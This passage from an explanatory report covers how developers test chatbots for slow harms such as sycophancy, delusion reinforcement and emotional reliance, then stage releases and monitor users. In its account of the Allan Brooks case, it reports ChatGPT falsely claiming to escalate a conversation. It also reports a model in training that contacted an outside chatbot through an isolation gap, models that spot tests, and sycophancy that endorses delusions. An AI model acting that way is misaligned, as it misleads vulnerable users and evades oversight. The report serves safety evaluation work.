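If the fortieth reply scores 6 in the conversation and 2 in a new chat, the conversation history accounts for the four-point difference. Some late messages make no sense alone, so testers may have to add a neutral summary of the earlier messages.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran their scenarios on four models, in 8,640 conversations averaging about 18 replies. They used GPT-5-mini to rate whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. On average, 86.7% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 57.2% for Google's Gemma 3, 43.8% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 25.8% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play. GPT-5 did best on depression (95.4%) and worst on addiction (71.6%). The paper did not test GPT-4o, so it can't confirm the improvement that Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported.

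GPT-5's replies helped 76.4% of the time at the first stage of a crisis and 93.0% of the time at the fourth. This is discouraging for slow harms, which testers most want to catch early. But the grader had each scenario's expected ending, so it may have judged innocent-looking early replies with hindsight. It also graded each exchange without the earlier ones, so it could not detect a pattern building up across several replies.

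The same data are relevant to Williams and Scurrell's argument that companies test for a typical adult. The odds of a helpful reply were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults, and slightly higher for children and teenagers. Age, sex and income together mattered far less than the choice of model and the type and stage of the crisis. However, GPT-5 simulated the elderly users, and real elderly people may write differently.

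The most thoroughly checked test of how chatbots handle suicide risk is VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used ten adult profiles in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians and an AI grader rated each conversation, which had at most 20 turns. In half the conversations, the AI grader found a high potential for harm because the chatbot never established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

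Tests for delusions differ in what they measure. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) runs 16 cases of 12 turns each and gives separate scores for confirming a delusion, enabling harm and offering help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds simulated users from Reddit posts, has them talk to GPT-5 and two other models for 34 turns, and tracks delusion-related language. The second method comes closer to measuring an effect on the user, but only if the simulated users' stated beliefs change as a real person's would.

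Sycophancy scores depend heavily on wording. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), earlier researchers found that just asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers on average across ten models. Others found that phrasing a user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy. A team that tests only one phrasing may mistake an effect of its wording for a difference between models.

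### Replaying real conversations

Testers can replay past conversations instead of inventing a user. They take a stored conversation, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model answer instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in all. Software removed identifying details, the new model wrote one reply per conversation, and a grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model so the researchers could check their forecasts.

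The method predicted some changes well. In 13 comparisons across three releases where the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times. OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts managed seven. But none of the 13 concerned emotional reliance or delusions, and for GPT-5.4 the full set of forecasts was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The forecasts closest to slow harms were poor:

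| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Comparing the forecasts with the previous model's rates would have given the wrong direction of change for all three. Williams and colleagues instead compared two replays and correctly predicted the fall in unsafe help with self-harm. The forecast for emotional reliance is a threefold underestimate whichever comparison is used.

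One possible cause is that the old model's replies stay in the conversation history. If those replies were reserved, the new model never enters the kind of intimate conversation that its own replies might have produced. But Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, and they attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product.

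Privacy rules also affect who is in the sample. OpenAI used conversations only from people who allowed it to use their data to improve models, and excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family may well choose a temporary chat. Outsiders can't access OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

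*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used a very different sample, 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers had current models from several companies answer each user message, and GPT-5.1 graded the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings. Because the researchers picked excerpts that showed these behaviours, the results don't measure how common the behaviours are. They show how a model responds once a conversation has already gone badly, which a random sample would rarely reveal.

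Most of the test uses excerpts of up to 20 messages, partly because people had to check by hand that no personal details remained. The researchers could not reliably anonymise much longer histories, so they ran those separately and did not release them. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, one model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and adding 350 earlier messages raised that rate to 41.1%.

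The choice of excerpts also complicates comparisons with the original chats. About 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o, and 86.2% of all the original replies showed delusional behaviours. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, 50.3% of its replies did. If a model endorses a delusion half the time and researchers keep only the conversations in which it did, the rate in a rerun will fall back towards half even if the model hasn't changed. The original product may also have behaved worse because it had memory or different instructions, in which case the replay underestimates the problem.

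### Does the proxy predict harm?

A proxy is worth using if models that score badly go on to harm more people. To find out, a team can run the test on several past models and compare the order of the scores with the order of harm later seen among users. It should count harm per user or per hour of use, because a popular model attracts more reports. Using more models makes the comparison more reliable, since a worthless test has a 1 in k! chance of ranking k models correctly, which is 1 in 6 for three models and 1 in 120 for five.

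Moore and colleagues provide a loose version of this check. They found delusional behaviours in 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 50.3% of GPT-4o's and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's, which fits GPT-4o's reputation. But that reputation is not a measured rate of harm, and three models are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Most of the excerpts also came from GPT-4o's own chats, so GPT-4o was continuing conversations in its own style, which may have made it look worse.

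The team should also run the test on a known bad release. The obvious choice is HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The team should set the pass mark using earlier models before running HH, so that hindsight doesn't influence the mark. It should also test some releases that caused no known trouble, because a test that fails every model would fail HH too. GG, the version OpenAI restored, would be a harder case. OpenAI is best placed to run this check because outsiders can't use a withdrawn version.

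Nobody appears to have published a test for slow harms that passes both checks. The closest evidence covers how models behave but not what happened to users. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, sycophancy fell by similar proportions in OpenAI's offline test and in live conversations, so the offline test did track live behaviour across that one change of model. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) checks test-set estimates of risk against 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether VERA-MH results carry over to real users' outcomes.

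A team could check its proxy more quickly by using the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which included five versions of one model, from cold to relationship-seeking. The team would run the proxy on each version and see whether the scores match the pattern of attachment that participants formed. This would take days and require no new participants, although a proxy that matches the results for one model might not do so for others.

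### Reasons to distrust a good score

Simulated users don't behave entirely like the vulnerable people they represent. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave them a median of 4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented their problems, but only 3 for how they communicated. The simulated users tended to repeat themselves, and clinicians' ratings of how open or guarded they were matched their profiles only 36.5% of the time. A test may therefore contain fewer guarded users than its designers think, and guarded users are the hardest for a model to help.

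Simulated patients can be made more realistic. *SimAI* (2026) gives each one a network of linked events, thoughts, feelings and behaviours, and different messages activate different parts of it. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and rated them more authentic than patients made by other methods. Still, failures in these tests deserve more trust than passes, because a reply that encourages suicide is a fault even if the patient is simulated.

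Models may also behave better because they recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues say has made reliable testing before release harder. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, and 5.38% of those from real use. The conventional tests mostly involved coding, mathematics and attempts to provoke scheming, so simulated conversations about loneliness may be harder to spot. Replayed conversations looked much more like real use, but anonymising them can leave clues. Moore and colleagues' software replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so the absence of any mention doesn't show that the test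 went unnoticed.

Graders can miss the same things as the models they judge. In the MIT simulations, GPT-5 wrote the distressed messages and a smaller model from the same family graded the replies, so the messages and the grading could both leave out a sign of distress that the family doesn't recognise. Checking graders against people helps. In the table, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but the studies used different statistics, so small differences mean little. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early version of the suicide test, and *PersistBench* (2026) tests for sycophancy that arises from a model's long-term memory.

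| Test | Grader's task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Judge whether a reply makes harm more likely | Not checked against clinicians |
| *VERA-MH Concept Paper* | Rate responses to suicide risk | Same rating as clinicians in 41% to 60% of conversations, depending on the measure |
| Bentley and colleagues | Rate responses to suicide risk | 0.81 with clinicians' consensus |
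| Moore and colleagues | Detect 16 behaviours linked to delusions | 0.57; correct 78% of the time |
| *PersistBench* | Detect sycophancy arising from memory | 0.54; correct 78% of the time on 50 samples |

The early VERA-MH grader was too lenient. It gave the top rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians, and never gave the worst rating, which clinicians gave 7% of the time. After revisions, graders agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77), and *VERA-MH* (2026) reports at least 0.77 for a later version. But the graders in Bentley and colleagues' study still missed 15% to 23% of the ratings of high potential harm. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, so other clinicians might agree less. The researchers advise against using a single model to judge itself.

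False alarms become a bigger problem in replays of ordinary conversations. If 32 replies in 100,000 encourage emotional reliance, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will add about 100 false alarms. People need to read a sample of the flagged replies before anyone acts on the total.

A published proxy can also become a training target. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader tests the finished model, a good score may partly mean that the model has learnt to give answers that the grader scores highly. Training against a good test is reasonable, but the release decision should then rest on different cases and on another company's grader that the training team has never used. VERA-MH's code and conversations are public, so outsiders can check the test and developers can train on it. A proxy that predicted harm in older models needs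 checking again once companies have trained against it.

### Five working days

This plan assumes that the team has already written its profiles, checked its grader against clinicians, tried the tests on past releases and set pass marks, because none of that work fits into the same week. The steps are in order of priority, and each uses the current version as the comparison.

| Day | Work | What it leaves uncovered |
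|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run short tests of sycophancy, delusions, reliance and crises; write prompts for anything that struck staff as odd | Faults that appear only in long conversations |
| 2 | Grade an overnight replay of recent conversations and of long histories from people who came to harm | People who withheld their data; users' reactions; new product features |
| 3 | Grade overnight runs of simulated users, including several sessions with memory | Whether real people would react the same way |
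| 4 | Have clinicians read a sample from both versions without knowing which is which | Harm that leaves no trace in a conversation |
| 5 | Repeat failed and borderline tests on the final checkpoint; report to whoever can stop the release | Loneliness, lost skills and changed beliefs among real users |

The short tests come first because they require few resources and would probably have caught HH. Replay comes before simulation because it uses conversations with real users. But a team launching a new voice or memory feature should run simulation before replay, since old conversations contain little evidence of how people will use the feature.

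Clinicians' time limits how many conversations they can review on the fourth day. Forty-five conversations of 4,000 words each, the maximum length in Bentley and colleagues' study, contain 180,000 words. Three clinicians who split them and read 200 words a minute would need five hours each, with no second opinions. The sample should include conversations the grader passed as well as those it flagged, so the clinicians can find what it missed.

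If the window shrinks to three days, the team can drop the simulated users and have clinicians read a smaller sample of replayed conversations on the second afternoon. It should keep the last day for the final checkpoint and the report, and list the simulated-user test in the report as not done.

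## Releasing in stages and deciding who can stop

Even after a thorough week of testing, a company knows almost nothing about how a new model affects real users' loneliness, skills or beliefs. It can begin to find out by releasing the model in stages, if the stages last long enough and some people stay on the old version for comparison. Releasing in stages also limits how many people a bad version reaches before someone stops it.

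### Designing the stages

For each stage, the company has to decide how many people get the new version, how long to wait before the next increase, what to measure and what result would stop the release. A stage should include enough people to detect the rarest harm it is meant to catch, and last long enough for that harm to appear. The company should choose people at random and assign a version to each person, not each conversation, so that nobody switches back and forth between the old and new versions.

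The stop rule should be written before the first stage begins, while nobody has a result to defend. It needs a measure, a limit, an action and the name of the person responsible for that action. For example, if the new version encourages emotional reliance in 20% more conversations than the old one, the head of safety pauses the release that day.

A team that checks five measures at each of four stages makes 20 comparisons, so at the usual 5% level it should expect one false alarm. A result at that level can be enough to justify a pause of a few days, which has minor consequences. Withdrawing the model has larger consequences, so the team can require a result at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of a wrongful withdrawal across all 20 comparisons at about 5%.

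The rule also needs a fixed ceiling for each measure, because a comparison with the old version can't reveal a fault that both versions share. The release should advance only when a named person approves it, so that a missed meeting or a broken dashboard delays it instead of letting it through.

### A schedule with numbers

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users. The schedule below reaches full release, apart from the holdback group, on day 45.

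| Stage | On the new version | Minimum wait | Measures | Could detect | Would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 people | 3 days | Complaints; graded samples of replies | Obvious flattery; distress at losing the old version | Anything that takes weeks |
| 2 | 1 million | 28 days | The same, plus weekly signs of psychosis or mania and a survey on attachment | Growing attachment; a doubling of psychosis or mania | Small increases; loss of friends or skills |
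| 3 | 10 million | 14 days | The same | Rarer faults that appear quickly; slower harms in the first million | Small increases; loss of friends or skills |
| 4 | 98 million, with 2 million held back | 180 days | The same, plus repeated surveys on loneliness and beliefs, and tests of unaided skill | Small increases; changes in loneliness, beliefs and skills | Harms that both versions cause; harms that take longer |

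To see how much the waits matter, suppose the new version eventually doubles the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, from 0.07% to 0.14%. The extra cases take 60 days to appear on average and follow the four-stage curve used earlier. Suppose also that the company compares people on the new version with everyone still on the old one, and that its software detects every case.

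After 28 days, 12% of the extra cases are visible, or about 84 among the million people in stage 2, on top of the 700 who would have shown signs anyway. The company has an 87% chance of detecting the difference. If it waited only 14 days, the chance would be 6%. Expanding to 10 million people after two weeks would eventually make the harm easy to detect, but it would expose ten times as many people to it. For slow harms, it is therefore usually better to lengthen an early stage than to enlarge it.

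If the new version raises the rate by only a tenth, releasing it to the first million people has about a one-in-eight chance of revealing the increase after six weeks. The comparison with the holdback group has a 95% chance of revealing it after 180 days. Real software misses cases and raises false alarms, so the actual chances would be lower. Surveys need far fewer people. The company needs about 6,300 answers from each group to detect a difference in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations.

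At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a 180-day holdback would span two or three major updates, so the company would be measuring their combined effect. It could keep a separate group on each version, but it would have to run and secure several old models at once. Some people will also stop using the chatbot during a long holdback, and they may be the ones it upset most, so the company should compare everyone it originally assigned to each group.

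If the new version clearly reduces a serious harm, keeping 2 million people on the old version becomes hard to defend, so the written rule should also specify what result would end the holdback early.

### Why ordinary rollouts miss slow harms

Companies mostly release in stages to catch crashes and other faults that appear within hours. That kind of check would have limited CrowdStrike's failure. OpenAI took two days to roll out the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. With the delays assumed above, even a three-day rollout would reveal fewer than one in 10,000 of the extra cases.

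During ordinary rollouts, companies also tend to measure approval and return visits, as OpenAI did in its A/B test of that update, and both can rise as a user becomes dependent. Full release then removes the comparison group, so if more users mention loneliness in January, the company can't tell whether the model or the winter caused the increase.

The "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed would rely on volunteers, who have agreed to take part and often give detailed comments. But people who sign up for an unfinished chatbot tend to be enthusiasts, who may know how chatbots go wrong and be more forgiving of mistakes. Few are likely to be new to chatbots or in the middle of a mental health crisis. This bias can also help because enthusiasts use the product more, so harms that depend on hours of use may appear sooner among them.

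A company can reduce the bias by inviting a random sample of users and reporting how many accept. It can also give half the volunteers the old version without telling any of them which version they have. This makes the comparison fair, but the results still apply only to people like the volunteers. Early access for businesses, such as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for trusted partners, probably reveals even less about how a lonely teenager would use a model.

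### Who can delay a launch

A rule for stopping a release works only if someone can enforce it even when that delays the launch. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee has been part of the board of the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

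The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, welcomed this testimony but doubts that the committee has enough staff and independence. The committee's members are part-time, there is no public evidence that it has its own staff, and Kolter is the only director of the nonprofit who does not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop a release over emotional dependence.

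The rules at other companies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. Only Anthropic's framework described a dedicated risk executive in detail.

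Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. That matters for slow harms, which can remain unknown until they have hurt people. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than its framework requires. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks.

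### When a rival releases a risky model

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change publicly. OpenAI also promised to first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new. The conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but the company itself judges whether it has met them. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could collectively weaken standards by measuring risk against their competitors. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had announced that it would update the framework but had not done so by September 2026.

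The clause makes little difference to slow harms, because the framework has no requirement on emotional dependence for OpenAI to relax.

### The pauses and waiting periods of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work on their most capable models. OpenAI's new process, which it described in November, requires a model and its safeguards to pass one safety review before staff use the model outside the research environment and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company was not yet ready to meet its own safety standards.

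Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays and proposed a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. The measures differ in what they delay:

| Measure | What has to wait | Does it delay public release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety reviews | Use by staff, then public release | Yes, if the evidence falls short |
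| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Indirectly |
| Anthropic's training delay, at least six weeks | Training of its next model | Indirectly |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | New frontier models, until its misuse filters improve | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, an experiment | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | No |
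| Amodei's proposed legal wait, initially 60 to 90 days | The same use, for models with significantly greater capabilities | No |

Anthropic could observe the full 14-day wait and still release the model to the public on the first day. The wait restricts research, so it gives testers more time only if the company also chooses to delay the release.

Critics have mostly asked whether the waits are long enough to slow AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout, while the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*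 (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate.

OpenAI's September pause came after a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping a model that quickly is valuable during a break-in but makes little difference to a harm that takes three months to notice.

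All these measures mainly target catastrophic risks, and none has a published rule for slow harms. 日本時事新聞 reports that after release, OpenAI looks for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, illicit copying of models and misbehaviour by the models. Emotional dependence and delusions are not on that list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, estimates the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. OpenAI does test for emotional reliance before release, but it has not said that a release must wait for a month of use by real people.

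### The case for releasing early

Delay can also harm users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was much less sycophantic than the version people had been using. On the schedule above, most users would have waited another 45 days for it, so GG would have remained their default for about 145 days after the rollback instead of 100. A company could allow a shorter wait for a version that measurably reduces a serious harm, and no wait for a return to a safer version. The company would need evidence of the improvement first, because nearly every developer expects its new model to be better.

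Real use also reveals faults that testers did not think of. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after limited use exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. This is a good reason to let some people use a model early, but not to give it to everyone at once. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a million people with one conversation each will run into it about 100 times, which is enough for a team looking for faults to find it.

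Competition is a harder objection to answer. Users may leave a cautious company for a careless one, and the delay then protects fewer people than it seems to. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. But Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

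These arguments concern the most powerful models and are weak when applied to an update to a chatbot's personality. A staged release also does not have to slow research, because engineers can work on the next model while people try the current one. The company still loses some revenue, but a rule that also bound its rivals would reduce that loss. Amodei thinks careful companies can also gain, because some recruits choose an employer for its responsible practices, which encourages other companies to copy those practices.

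Early users also have a claim to be asked for their consent. People in India who used GPT-4 through Bing in 2022 did not know they were trying it. In stage 2 of the schedule, a million people take on a risk mainly for the benefit of the other 99 million. A company can tell users that it runs such trials and let them decline, without revealing which version each person has. It can also leave children out of the early stages, but then the full release is the first trial on children.

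Downloadable models need more caution because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but if people had been running HH on their own computers, many could have kept it. The developer also can't hold back a comparison group or see who comes to harm. Publishing the weights does let outside researchers keep testing an old version for years. A developer can keep most of that benefit by offering the model through its own service first and publishing the weights only after the holdback comparison is complete.

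## Monitoring for slow harms after release

A holdback group helps only if the company collects evidence about what happens to users. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress in March 2025, but by October it had examined a sample and published the results. Companies can also survey users and learn from complaints, clinicians and public records of incidents.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

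On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show possible signs of three problems in a given week. Platformer converted the shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
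| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, asked clinicians to review them, and used software to flag conversations that matched. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI did not give the sample size or the software's error rates, and it warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

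Small error rates matter a great deal when the signs are this rare. Suppose the software finds a share s of the users who really show signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. If it flags a share q of all users, the true share is

(q − f) / (s − f).

The table below assumes that 0.07% is the raw share flagged and that the software finds 80% of real cases.

| Other users wrongly flagged | True share of users | People among 800 million |
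|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.050% | 400,000 |
| 6 in 10,000 | 0.013% | 100,000 |

In the last row, the software is right about 99.94% of the people without signs, yet six of every seven flags are false alarms. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI may already have corrected its figures for such errors. But OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

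A clinician can find false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations, but missed cases are harder to find. If 2 in 10,000 unflagged conversations contain a missed case, a clinician would have to read 5,000 on average to find one. It is quicker to read mostly conversations that the software scored just below its threshold, then weight the results to represent all unflagged conversations.

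Heavy users also have more chances to set off a false alarm. If the software checks messages one at a time and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000, then each week it will flag about 0.01% of healthy people who send 10 messages and 0.5% of those who send 500. Heavy use would then appear to go with psychosis even if the two were unrelated.

Even an exact count of users in crisis would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because people already in distress seek out chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which almost half of the severely distressed adults who used generative AI turned to it for help. OpenAI's estimates have no comparison group and no measurements of the same people before they used ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could be causing many of these crises, causing none, or preventing others.

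The same software is better suited to checking whether a fix changed the model. OpenAI estimated that its October update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real conversations by 65% for both mental health and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. These estimates don't measure whether fewer people became ill or dependent as a result. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates of distress.

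### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using a tool that shows researchers summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

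A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each problem. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), was distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's belief in a government plot. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300. The Decoder reports the study's rates as 1 in 1,200 for emotional attachment and 1 in 2,500 for dependency.

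Over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This test is lenient because it counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Most of these figures measure how a conversation could harm someone, because the researchers usually could not see what happened afterward. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. Both rates are probably underestimates, because people who come to regret Claude's advice may never return to say so, and people who still believe a delusion don't see anything to regret.

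The study treats each conversation separately, which is a serious limitation for slow harms. If someone asked Claude every night whether their partner was cheating, those conversations would appear unrelated, and perhaps all of them mild. Companies can link a person's conversations when they have a reason to. OpenAI, for example, has developed "safety summaries" that give ChatGPT context about risks that become clear only over time. So far these summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence.

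Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026 asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back. Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often when tested on continuing conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. The company could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new examples, whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked if they had not asked Claude.

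OpenAI may have similar internal data. Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on a document that an employee leaked. Nearly half of the chats seeking advice were about relationships and other interpersonal problems, and OpenAI's researchers warned that the advice could inflame emotions. The difference between 6% for Claude and 15% for ChatGPT may come as much from different definitions as from different users.

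### Surveys, complaints and reports from clinicians

Conversation logs contain only what people type, so a company has to ask users about their friends, sleep or work. Repeated surveys of the same users can show whether these change. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed users of the mental health chatbot Ash through their first four weeks. Users with more active days, sessions and minutes tended to function better at week four, but each measure explained only about 0.6% to 2.2% of the variation left after accounting for how well users functioned at the start. People who felt better may also have been more inclined to keep using Ash. Van Swearingen and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of such chatbots rarely monitored for harms, such as an inflated view of oneself.

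Like a holdback comparison, a survey needs to keep following people who stop using the product. It also has to ask about the right things from the start, because nobody can go back and measure how lonely a user was last year. Asking how someone feels at the end of a chat doesn't show whether any benefit lasts. In 2025, Anthropic found that people's language often became more positive during emotional conversations with Claude, but a researcher told Axios that the company could not claim lasting benefits (*How Claude became an emotional support bot*, 2025).

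Complaints arrive quickly and can reveal problems nobody had thought to measure, but satisfied users rarely complain. In Anthropic's data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, including ones where they had apparently adopted a false belief.

People who do try to complain may not reach anyone. In 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks for nearly a month that the world's fate was in his hands. When he realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, and it falsely told him it was escalating the conversation for internal review. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of the episode and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Such alerts are little use unless someone acts on them, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team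 Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

Support groups collect accounts that companies may never see. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to one such group, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and others close to the user. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and in about half of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. In the 64 reports that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months.

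Isolation was 54 percentage points more common in reports from other people than in users' own reports, and loss of insight was 38 points more common. Someone in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, and families may be more likely to report severe or conspicuous cases. The form for families also asked directly whether the person had become isolated, which may explain part of the gap in isolation. The four deaths by suicide could only be reported by other people. A monitoring system that accepts reports only from users will therefore miss some of the worst outcomes.

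Clinicians can establish whether someone has a psychotic illness, which is not possible from a chat log or an unverified report. But they see only people who seek care, and they have to ask about chatbots. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, so the chat log contained the only warning before her death.

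Incident databases mostly collect cases that have already become public. Williams and Scurrell cite counts from Stanford's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, covering all kinds of AI harm. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press attention. These databases are useful for finding examples to turn into tests, but they can't be used to estimate how common a slow harm is.

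### How drug regulators find harms after approval

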